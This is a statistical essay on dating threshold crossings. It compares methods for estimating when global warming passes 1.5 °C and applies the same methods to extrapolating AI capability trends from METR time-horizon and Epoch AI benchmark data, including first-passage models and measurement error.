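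An even steeper recent trend gives an earlier date. *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past* (ten Brinke, 2026) describes an analysis in which warming sped up from 0.18 °C per decade in 1971–2010 to 0.40 °C per decade in 2011–2025. In that analysis, extending the faster rate gives a crossing of 1.5 °C by 2028. The exceptional warmth of 2024 and 2025 explains part of the acceleration, and so part of the shift to an earlier date.

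### How much to smooth

Reschenhofer uses no climate model and lets the trend curve. The method, called the Hodrick–Prescott filter, chooses the trend values $F_t$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (X_t - F_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \big[(F_t - F_{t-1}) - (F_{t-1} - F_{t-2})\big]^2$$

where $X_t$ is the temperature reading at time $t$. The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in slope, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a straighter trend. Reschenhofer extends each trend at its average slope over the last five years.

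The date depends heavily on $\lambda$. For monthly data up to December 2024, light smoothing gives a crossing in December 2027 and medium smoothing gives May 2031. With heavy smoothing, the trend doesn't cross 1.5 °C in the near future. Reschenhofer sets aside heavy smoothing because it fits the most recent years poorly, and those years matter most for a forecast. This is reasonable, but the data alone don't determine the choice. Light smoothing keeps bumps in the trend that Reschenhofer considers too detailed to be real, and medium smoothing keeps a mid-twentieth-century slowdown that was probably part of a natural cycle in the Atlantic.

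Reschenhofer also checks whether these trends are compatible with 2024 being the first year above 1.5 °C. The check adds random variation, with the same year-to-year correlation as the real record, to each trend in 10,000 simulations and counts how many first exceed 1.5 °C in 2024 or earlier.

| Annual dataset | Smoothing | Trend crosses 1.5 °C | Simulations with a first year above 1.5 °C by 2024 |
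|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | Lighter | 2030 | 14% |
| HadCRUT5 | Heavier | 2031 | 12% |
| GISTEMP | Lighter | 2030 | 11% |
| GISTEMP | Heavier | 2032 | 7% |

The percentages measure how unusual 2024 would be if the trend crossed in those years, not the chances that it will. A reading this early would be uncommon but not strange if the trend crossed around 2031, so the annual data are only weak evidence against a crossing then.

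The monthly data give a stronger result. Even if the trend crosses in December 2027, fewer than 5% of the simulations have at least eight months above the threshold, as 2024 did. Reschenhofer concludes that the crossing will probably come before 2028 and could well come before 2027.

There are reasons to doubt the earlier date. The simulations have no separate term for El Niño, so a rare result could mean that the trend is higher than it seems or that 2024 was unusually warm relative to the trend. Reschenhofer also chose the test after the hot months had occurred, which makes a striking result more likely. Later evidence also weakens the case for the earlier date. If human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and rises by 0.027 °C a year, it is about 1.40 °C in 2026.

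### The average crossing and the crossing of the average

Climate models add a physical account of how the planet responds to greenhouse gases. Scientists run many of them to get an ensemble, a collection of possible temperature paths. They can average the paths and see when the average crosses the threshold, or find when each path crosses and average the dates. The two methods usually give different dates.

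Suppose the threshold is six units away and two paths rise at steady rates of one and three units a year. They cross after six years and two years, so the mean crossing time is four years. The average path rises at two units a year and crosses after three. It crosses before the mean time because the slow path crosses three years after it, while the fast path crosses only one year before it. The average path always crosses before the mean time when straight paths start at the same level and rise at different positive rates.

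If we add a third path that never rises, the average path moves at 4/3 units a year and still crosses after 4.5 years, but the mean crossing time is infinite. A planner can't tell from either number that one path in three never crosses, but can see it in a list of the three crossing times.

The statistician Victor de la Peña and co-authors studied this choice in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space Science*. They assume that each of $n$ simulated paths is equally likely to be the true one. Their preferred estimate is the mean of the $T_i$, where $T_i$ is the time at which path $i$ first reaches the threshold. If the paths are equally likely, this estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the crossing time of the average path. The distribution of the $T_i$ also gives the chance of a crossing by any date.

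For paths that don't all cross before the simulation ends, they propose another estimate. It replaces each path with its running maximum and averages these across the ensemble. The estimate is the time $A(r)$ at which this average reaches the threshold $r$. Under certain conditions, the expected crossing time lies within the bounds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A(r/2) \le E[T] \le 2A(r)$$

These bounds are wide. In the two-path example, they place the mean crossing time of four years somewhere between nine months and six years.

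De la Peña and colleagues tested the estimates on falling rainfall rather than the 1.5 °C limit, using 19 climate models for each of two regions.

| Estimate of the crossing date | Mediterranean | US Southwest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 19 crossing dates | 2010 | infinite |
| Median of the 19 crossing dates | 2018 | 2011 |
| Crossing of the average path | 2035 | 2018 |
| Crossing of the average running maximum | 2008 | 2004 |

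In the Southwest, three of the 19 paths never cross the threshold, which makes the mean crossing year infinite. Leaving them out gives a mean of 2004 but discards exactly the models in which the crossing never happens. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the middle path. De la Peña and colleagues prefer the running-maximum estimate here because drought in the Southwest had already begun by 2011, but one outcome in one region is weak evidence for a method.

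In the Mediterranean, the average path crosses 25 years later than the mean crossing date, the reverse of the example with straight paths. The likely reason is that one dry year can push a single path over the threshold early, while averaging 19 paths smooths out most of this annual variation. The mean crossing date therefore reflects the first extreme year in each path, while the average path's crossing is closer to a change in the long-term climate.

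### Carbon Brief's estimate and its revision

For the Paris limit, the individual paths need smoothing before their crossings are dated. In an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Hausfather smooths the observed temperatures up to 2023 with a local regression, which gives nearby years more weight than distant ones. He then smooths the projections of 37 climate models in the same way, shifts each one to match the observed level in 2023, and records the year in which it passes 1.5 °C.

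The median crossing year is 2030, and 90% of the models cross between 2028 and 2036. Carbon Brief's 2020 analysis gave 2032, with a range of 2026 to 2042. Hausfather attributes the earlier date to higher estimates of how much the world has already warmed and to a larger set of model runs. The range narrowed because three more years of observations left less time for the models to diverge.

Aligning the models with observations also narrows the range. The IPCC's collection of model runs has the same central date of 2030 but a range from 2021 to 2046, partly because the models disagree about today's temperature. Alignment removes that disagreement but not the uncertainty in the observed temperature. Hausfather's results for individual temperature records show how much this uncertainty affects the estimate.

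| Temperature record | Long-term warming by 2023 | Median crossing year | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth | 1.41 °C | 2027 | 2025–2031 |
| HadCRUT5 | 1.30 °C | 2030 | 2028–2036 |
| NASA GISTEMP | 1.24 °C | 2032 | 2029–2040 |
| NOAA GlobalTemp | 1.22 °C | 2033 | 2030–2041 |
| Average of the four | 1.30 °C | 2030 | 2028–2036 |

The records differ mainly in their station data, sea temperatures and methods of filling gaps, especially in the nineteenth century. A difference of 0.19 °C in past warming moves the median crossing date by six years. The headline range of 2028 to 2036 doesn't include the uncertainty from these differences, so even the central date for Berkeley Earth falls outside it.

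The IPCC's dates have moved for similar reasons. In its 2018 report, the IPCC expected a crossing between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate, and in its 2021 report it moved this to the early 2030s, as RealClimate noted. Between the two reports, it raised its estimate of the warming between 1850–1900 and 2006–2015 from 0.87 to 0.94 °C, according to the IPCC's *Figure Cross-Chapter Box CLIMATE.2*. At 0.2 °C per decade, the extra 0.07 °C brings the crossing forward by three and a half years, although it reflects no new warming.

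Some model-based estimates are later. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* gives 2035, with a range of 2031 to 2040, and cites an earlier estimate of 2033 by Diffenbaugh and Barnes. A more recent study that ten Brinke describes combines observations with model projections and gives 2029.

The range of estimated crossing dates is wider for more distant thresholds. Hausfather's analysis puts the crossing of 2 °C in 2048, with a range from 2040 to 2062. That range spans 22 years, compared with eight for 1.5 °C, because the models' projections have more time to diverge.

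### Which uncertainties matter most

In *Is 1.5 °C of global warming inevitable and if so, when?*, Milinski, Fischer and colleagues (2021) separated the sources of uncertainty. For warming to date, they used the published error estimates of the HadCRUT5 temperature record. They estimated future human-caused warming with a simple model of the planet's energy balance, tuned to the range of climate sensitivities that the research literature supports. They measured natural variability using a climate model that others had run many times with slightly different starting conditions. These runs share the same physics and emissions, so any difference between them is natural variability.

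Their ranking, from largest to smallest, was:

1. differences in how strongly models respond to future emissions
2. uncertainty about warming to date
3. natural variability

Natural variability comes last because the crossing concerns a 20-year average. For the first single year above 1.5 °C, it would matter far more.

The ranking applies to 2021 and may not hold as the threshold gets closer, because a shorter remaining distance reduces uncertainty about the future response but not about past warming. In the calculation from Forster and colleagues' figures, the range of possible warming rates spreads the crossing date over little more than three years. At the warming rate used in that calculation, a 0.19 °C disagreement between temperature records shifts the crossing date by seven years.

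Emissions make little difference to the earliest plausible dates. Milinski and colleagues defined the earliest date as the one with a 5% chance of a crossing. It fell in the 20-year period 2013–2032 (midpoint 2022) for every scenario except the one with the highest emissions. The central estimates differed more, from 2018–2037 with the highest emissions to 2022–2041 with the deepest cuts. *Near-Term Inevitability, Long-Term Choice* also finds that when climate models first exceed 1.5 °C does not depend on the emissions scenario, but that emissions cuts can delay 3 °C by up to 20 years.

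Emissions affect whether the crossing happens at all. Under the deepest cuts, Milinski and colleagues gave a 71% chance of crossing 1.5 °C by 2100. *Will we cross 1.5C?* (2021), an abstract from eight months later that uses the same framework, lowered this to 58% and moved the central period from 2022–2041 to 2026–2045. Because this leaves a 42% chance of no crossing by 2100, the distribution has a median date but no date by which a crossing is 90% likely.

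### What one hot year reveals

Climate scientists also use early readings above 1.5 °C to infer when the underlying level of warming will cross it. Noisy readings tend to cross first, but if scientists know the noise and the trend, they can estimate how much earlier.

Bevacqua and colleagues started with thresholds the world has already passed (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 °C). For each one, they compared the first single year above the threshold with the first 20-year period whose average reached it. That year always fell inside the period. They then made the same comparison for 1.5 °C in climate models, using one run from each model whose warming over 1981–2014 was compatible with observations.

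Under the scenario closest to current policies, the first year above 1.5 °C fell inside the 20-year period in all 26 models. Under the two scenarios with higher emissions, it did so in at least 96% of models. Under the two with deep emissions cuts, it did so in about 75%, because in some of those runs the long-term average reaches 1.5 °C well after the first year above it, or never reaches it.

The result is so strong when warming is fast because a 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C begins about ten years before the trend reaches that level. At 0.026 °C a year, the trend is then 0.26 °C below the threshold. A year at that point would have to be 3.1 standard deviations warmer than the trend to cross, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. Bevacqua and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 20,000 artificial temperature series for each combination of trend and noise.

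The artificial series matter because 26 models are a small sample. Even if the models were independent, 26 successes out of 26 would, at 95% confidence, be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Bevacqua and colleagues caution that the fractions are not true probabilities, because nobody chose the set of models to represent the full range of possible outcomes.

Their conclusion also depends on emissions after the hot year. If the warming rate fell to 0.005 °C a year, a fifth of its recent value, the chance that 2024 lies inside the 20-year period would drop to about 50%.

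The result is nearly certain but doesn't narrow down the date much. If 2024 is the first year of the period, the midpoint comes around 2034. If 2024 falls later in the period, the midpoint is earlier and could already be past. The hot year therefore gives an upper limit of about 2034, and most of the extrapolations and model ensembles already put the crossing before then.

### Twelve months and longer runs

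The climate scientist Alex Cannon used a stricter signal, twelve months in a row at least 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. According to Copernicus and Berkeley Earth, June 2024 was the twelfth such month. A year that averages 1.5 °C usually has some months below it, so a twelve-month run is harder to reach and should come later relative to the long-term crossing.

Cannon used climate model simulations to compare when the first twelve-month run above 1.5 °C occurred with when the long-term temperature crossed that level. In most models, the long-term crossing came first. Eos' *We're about to reach the Paris Agreement limit if we haven't already* puts the probability of this at 76% under the scenario closest to current policies. Axios' *Paris climate target nearer than thought as Earth heats faster* (2025) gives about 80%.

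Eos and Axios describe the probability differently. Eos presents it as the chance that the twelve months fall within the 20-year period, which would make Cannon's result weaker than that of Bevacqua and colleagues. Axios presents it as the chance that the long-term level has already passed 1.5 °C, a much stronger claim. Axios's description fits better with Cannon's remarks to Eos and with Reschenhofer's summary of the study.

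Cannon's 76% to 80% probability that the crossing came before mid-2024 is hard to reconcile with the best estimates of the underlying level of warming. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C a year later. ECMWF's *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show* reports about 1.4 °C from several methods. These estimates have wide error ranges and don't rule out an earlier crossing, but they draw on the whole temperature record, while Cannon's probability uses one feature of it.

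The models may also overstate how informative the twelve-month run was. Their scenarios use projected emissions from 2015 onwards, so they leave out the 2020 rules on cleaner shipping fuel, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 Tonga eruption. Cannon lists these as possible reasons why the run came earlier than the models projected. If some of them added heat, a real run could occur at a lower level of long-term warming than a simulated one. Robert Rohde of Berkeley Earth told Eos that their effect was probably small.

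A long hot spell can occur without much of a warming trend, which is another reason for caution. Reschenhofer points out that for 15 months in 1877 and 1878, temperatures were at least 0.24 °C above the average of the preceding three years, although the early record is less reliable. The corresponding figure for Cannon's twelve months is 0.26 °C.

Rosen, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning of Crossing the 1.5°C Global Temperature Change Threshold*, turn readings of different lengths into waiting times. They assume that current policies continue and give the period within which the crossing has a 66% chance of following:

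| Average above 1.5 °C | Crossing likely within |
|---|---|
| One year | 11 years |
| Three years | 5 years |
| Five years | 2 years |

The three-year average for 2023–2025 was above 1.5 °C in the Copernicus data, so a crossing by 2030 is likely under this rule. SciDev.Net reported that the World Meteorological Organization's average of eight datasets for the same years was 1.48 °C ± 0.13 °C. That average is too low to meet the three-year condition.

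The five-year condition may soon be met. Copernicus considers it virtually certain that 2026 will be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* (2026) projects about 1.7 °C for 2027. With those values, the average for 2023–2027 would be at least 1.55 °C, and a crossing by the end of 2029 would be likely under the rule. But the five years would include two El Niño events, one at each end, which would make them warmer than a typical five-year period on the same trend. The rule would therefore probably give a date that is too early.

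The models behind the rule may underestimate the rate of warming. In Rosen and colleagues' current-policy scenario, the central estimate for the crossing is about 2040, and the chance of a first year above 1.5 °C in 2024 is 1 in 25. An observation that unlikely under a model is some evidence against it. If the real trend is faster, the crossing will tend to follow a hot year sooner than the table suggests.

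### What the methods depend on

All of these estimates use a fixed physical scale, so a tenth of a degree is the same amount of warming in 1900 as in 2026. Climate scientists can also run a new thermometer or satellite alongside the old one for years before replacing it, while researchers who link AI benchmarks have to rely on shared tasks or models. Even with these advantages for climate scientists, disagreement about the nineteenth-century baseline shifts the estimated crossing date by several years.

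Climate scientists can check their methods against a long record. Instrumental temperatures go back to 1850, and the 20-year averages for thresholds up to 1.0 °C are now complete, so Bevacqua and colleagues could test their rule on five real crossings before applying it to 1.5 °C. The record is also long enough to estimate the noise precisely. Bevacqua and colleagues put its standard deviation between 0.081 and 0.087 °C, depending on the dataset, and Reschenhofer finds no clear change in the month-to-month correlation after the first 30 years.

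There has been only one real approach to 1.5 °C, so the conditional estimates of Cannon and of Rosen and colleagues depend on many approaches simulated by models with realistic physics. The simulations show how often a hot year or a twelve-month run comes before the long-term crossing. Such models can also project a change in the rate of warming before it appears in the data. In 2024, Copernicus's straight-line extrapolation gave a crossing in 2033, while Hausfather's model-based estimate gave 2030. Hausfather attributed the difference to a modest acceleration that most of the models projected and a 30-year linear trend might miss.

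## Crossing dates extrapolated from AI benchmark trends

### METR's forecast of a one-month time horizon

Copernicus extends a straight line through past temperatures until it reaches 1.5 °C. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) does much the same for AI, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon and extending it to one month.

METR counts a month as 167 working hours. It chose one month as the threshold partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. The crossing date also depends on the success rate required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was doubling at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it would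 reach one month about 14 months later.

The regression is

$$\log(\text{time horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \times \text{release date}$$

and the doubling time is $\log 2/\beta$. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, this came to 212 days. METR illustrates the extrapolation with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is 257 times as long, or eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, the slightly different figure in METR's example, eight doublings take 4.8 years. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the crossing comes in late 2029. If every horizon were really half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were really twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

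METR estimated the error in the doubling time with a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on randomly resampled data to see how much the result varies. Each of the 10,000 rounds drew families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task. METR recalculated every model's horizon from each sample and fitted a new line. The middle 95% of doubling times ran from 171 to 249 days. Drawing families first matters because a model that solves one crossword task will probably solve the next, so ten similar tasks provide less evidence than ten different ones.

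The slope of the trend is more certain than the horizon of any single model because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy sample of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the trend line without changing its slope much.

To account for three more kinds of error in the crossing date, METR resampled the models, tried ten combinations of statistical settings, and multiplied each task's human time by a random factor. The resulting 80% interval runs from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate in late 2029. Most of the interval's width comes from the limited number of tasks and runs. The random factors differ from task to task, so they don't account for any error that all the tasks share.

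Unlike a first-passage distribution, this interval leaves out the randomness of future progress. Each bootstrap round produces one line, which crosses 167 hours on one date, so the spread of dates describes how well the data determine the past trend. Suppose progress also varies randomly, with the volatility of 0.6 doublings per root year from the earlier example. Over eight doublings, this variation alone gives the date a standard deviation of about 0.8 years. METR's 80% interval is about two years wide, which implies roughly the same standard deviation. Including both sources of uncertainty would widen the interval to nearly three years.

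METR also left out changes in the rate of progress and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which it considers the sources of most of its uncertainty. The rate may already have changed, since models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. Extending the 2024–2025 trend put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR had much less confidence in this trend, which was based on only six models, but choosing it over the longer trend moved the central date by about two years, as much as the width of the 80% interval.

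### The trend in November 2026

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is 2.1 doublings away, and the trend would reach it about seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release, by about the middle of 2027.

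An error in the current level could move this date considerably. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times that estimate. An interval of the same relative width around 40 hours would run from 18 to 220 hours. At the lower end, the crossing would be almost a year away, and at the upper end it would already have happened. The longer tasks in the new suite should narrow the interval if their human completion times are accurate. For the January 2026 version of the suite, METR (2026) measured these times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

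ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human task-completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the crossing date by about four months at the current doubling rate, or by more than eight months at the older rate of 212 days per doubling.

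Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI can do may not rise steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier doublings in METR's trend were easier for this reason. The recent doublings were harder but came faster, so the difficulty of the tasks AI can do has probably accelerated more than the time-horizon chart suggests.

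The shape of the curve could also change before the horizon reaches a month. METR found that an exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date. But an AI that could complete every task experts can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI could exist.

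Cotra gives a reason this might begin at horizons of a few weeks. People usually split month-long software projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing the work among copies of itself. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. At the current rate, the horizon would then reach 167 hours in less than three more months.

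### Epoch AI's forecast of general capability

Epoch AI's index provides a second way to date the same threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and uses the index's original units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the frontier would reach about 4.4 in October 2028.

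A score of 4.4 has no obvious practical meaning, so Epoch AI's researchers related capability $C$ to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that both datasets cover and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, and the conversion is

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

A rate of 0.55 units a year implies a doubling time of about four months, close to METR's current figure. The paper converts the forecast for October 2028 to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

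These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours. At a score of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The difference matters for the one-month threshold because the interval's lower end, 2.6 weeks, is 437 hours in calendar weeks, well past a working month, but only 104 hours in working weeks.

By the same formula, a horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a score of 3.74. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach that score two years after GPT-5, in August 2027. Varying only the rate within its interval gives dates from March 2027 to January 2028.

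Converting index scores to time horizons adds further error. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the formula gives horizons of about 3 and 6.5 hours, while METR estimated about 4.8 and 12 hours. If the formula continues to underestimate horizons, the crossing will come a few months earlier than it implies.

Epoch AI's researchers tested the extrapolation by fitting a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low. The test was hard because they deliberately chose the moment when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and every later record in the test came from one of them. But one test over one year is weak evidence of how often the 95% interval for a three-year forecast would contain the true value.

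### Why percentage scores need an S-curve

The time horizon and Epoch AI's index have no upper limit, but most benchmarks report a percentage. A straight line can't describe a percentage for long. If a score rises from 40% to 70% in one year, the line reaches 100% a year later and then keeps going. Real scores usually rise slowly while almost every task is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. The usual model of this pattern is the logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

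$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the initial growth rate, and $t_0$ is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling and growth begins to slow.

Long before $t_0$, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is approximately

$$S(t) \approx K e^{-r t_0}\, e^{r t}$$

Well before it bends, a logistic curve with growth rate $r$, ceiling $K$ and midpoint $t_0$ grows almost exponentially. Early scores therefore determine $r$ and the product $K e^{-r t_0}$, but they don't determine $K$ and $t_0$ separately. A low ceiling with an early bend fits them about as well as a high ceiling with a late one.

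The table shows four curves that all start at 1% and at first double about every six months.

| Ceiling | Score after 18 months | Score after 3 years | Time to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 39% | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 7.4% | 36% | 3.9 years |
| 65% | 7.2% | 33% | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 7.0% | 28% | never |

After 18 months, the highest and lowest curves differ by half a percentage point. On a benchmark with 200 independent questions, the sampling error of a score near 7% is about 1.8 points, so nobody could tell the curves apart. But one of them reaches 60% about two years later, and another never does. Predicting when a score will cross a low threshold is much easier. The curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% reach 20% after 2.3 and 2.5 years, respectively.

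METR does not fit a logistic curve to time horizons, partly because the estimated ceiling would be unstable. Growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

Forecasters can avoid estimating the ceiling by assuming it is 100%, as Epoch AI does. This is only approximately right, because errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the curve should start at 25% instead of zero, because guessing alone gives that score.

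Even with the ceiling fixed, a forecaster still has to estimate the benchmark's difficulty. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat early part of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. A forecast based on that estimate would predict too late a date for reaching a high score.

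Once a benchmark's difficulty and slope are well known, forecasters can use the index to estimate when models will reach any score. On ARC-AGI, with the slope of 0.21 given earlier, a model needs about 10 more index points to go from 50% to 90%, and another 11 to reach 99%. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the first step takes nine months and the second takes ten. If 2% of the answer key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 98% and never reach 99%.

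### Three methods applied to one threshold

Epoch AI publishes the data needed to compare a point extrapolation, a confidence band and a first-passage distribution. It lists 13 reasoning models that each set a new record on the index, from o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6 points) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5). On this scale, a time horizon of one working month corresponds to about 176 points. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…* (Hong, 2026). The dates below therefore compare the methods as of June 2026 and are not a current forecast.

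A straight line through the 13 records rises by 14.2 points a year and reaches 176 in early June 2027. The records typically deviate from the line by 1.2 points, or one month of progress, so the usual regression formula gives a narrow uncertainty band around it. A bootstrap over the 13 models should give a similar band.

The steps between record scores give an estimate of the volatility for the first-passage distribution. These steps are uneven even after adjusting for the different gaps between releases, and a Brownian path with a volatility of about 4.4 points per square-root year would produce steps of this size.

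| Method | What it allows to vary | 90% range for reaching 176 points |
|---|---|---|
| Point extrapolation | nothing | early June 2027 only |
| Confidence band | level and slope of the past trend | mid-April to late July 2027 |
| First passage, rate known | future progress | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| First passage, rate estimated | future progress and the average rate | December 2026 to May 2028 |

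The confidence band spans less than four months, while the last of the first-passage ranges spans 17 months. The band gives a 5% chance of a crossing before mid-April 2027, and the first-passage model with an estimated rate gives 39%. Someone working on a safeguard that takes ten months to build would reach very different conclusions from these two probabilities.

The methods give such different results because they treat deviations from the trend differently. In the regression, how far one model is above the line doesn't help predict how far above it the next will be. In Brownian motion, gains and losses persist, so a path that has risen above the trend tends to stay there. The average rate is also harder to estimate under Brownian motion, because the estimate depends only on the first and last levels. With 21 months of data, its standard error is 3.3 points a year, compared with 0.6 in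 the regression.

The true range probably lies between the two. Errors in the readings inflate the volatility estimate, especially when two records come close together. Nearly a third of the variance estimate comes from one step, a gain of 2.4 points in the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The 90% intervals for those two models overlap, so much of that gain could be noise. But a new training method can give lasting gains that later models build on, which a regression with independent errors can't represent. Thirteen records are too few to show how much of the variation persists.

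All of these ranges also leave out changes in the average rate and the error in converting one working month to 176 points.

### When the trend crosses and when a model does

Forecasters often estimate when a trend will cross a threshold by finding the dates at which the edges of a confidence band meet it. With a 90% band, the trend line probably crosses between those two dates, but they don't give the chance that some model will have exceeded the threshold by either date. With enough data on a stable trend, the band would shrink almost to a line, yet the first model above the threshold could still appear before or after the trend line crosses it.

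One reason is that individual models score above or below the trend line. On the day the line reaches 176 points, a new record-setting model would have about an even chance of scoring below 176. A model above the trend can reach that score earlier, and the typical deviation in Epoch AI's list equals about a month of progress along the trend.

Release dates, by contrast, delay a crossing, because it can't happen until the next strong model is released. The 13 records came 16 to 104 days apart, and the average wait from a randomly chosen day to the next record is about a month.

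The first crossing also tends to come earlier when more developers are releasing models. Suppose five developers each release a model at about the same time, and the models' true time horizons scatter around a common trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The best of the five will be 0.58 doublings above the trend on average. At 3.6 months per doubling, some model will then cross the threshold about two months before the trend does. METR and Epoch AI fit their lines to leading models, so the lines already include much of this advantage. A line fitted to all models would give too late a date for the first crossing.

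Forecasters can use simulation to include all of these effects when predicting the first model above the threshold. Each run draws a possible trend, a series of release dates and each model's deviation from the trend, then records the first release whose true capability exceeds the threshold. The share of runs with a crossing by a given date is the forecast probability of a crossing by then, which the builders of a safeguard need to know. The method is similar to dating the crossing separately in each path of a climate ensemble, except that AI forecasters have to base the simulated paths on a few years of releases instead of a physical model.

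Neither *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* nor *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a first-passage model to its benchmark data. The first paper, from METR, leaves improving the overall forecast's statistical intervals to future work. Li and colleagues do calculate full distributions of waiting times, but they assume the size of each improvement instead of estimating it from benchmark scores.

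## Measurement error and changes of test suite

METR's forecast extends a line through the time horizons of successive models. Each horizon is an estimate that depends on the tasks in the suite and the curve METR fits to the results. When evaluators replace a suite that has become too easy for models, the estimates for older models change too, and so does the apparent rate of progress.

### From passes and fails to a time horizon

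METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, scores every run as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a skilled human a time $t$, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and the slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It fits each model separately and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

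Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. A curve with that slope predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has none on which the curve predicts a success rate below a third.

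A shallow curve also turns small errors in the success rate into large errors in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would be about 24 hours, and if it passed 40%, about 6 hours. The suite contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each task counts as one independent pass or fail, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points, almost enough to double or halve the horizon.

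METR gets its confidence intervals by recalculating the horizon on resampled tasks and runs. Most of the intervals below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger version of the suite. The one for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra.

| Model | Suite version | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit as a multiple of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
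| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

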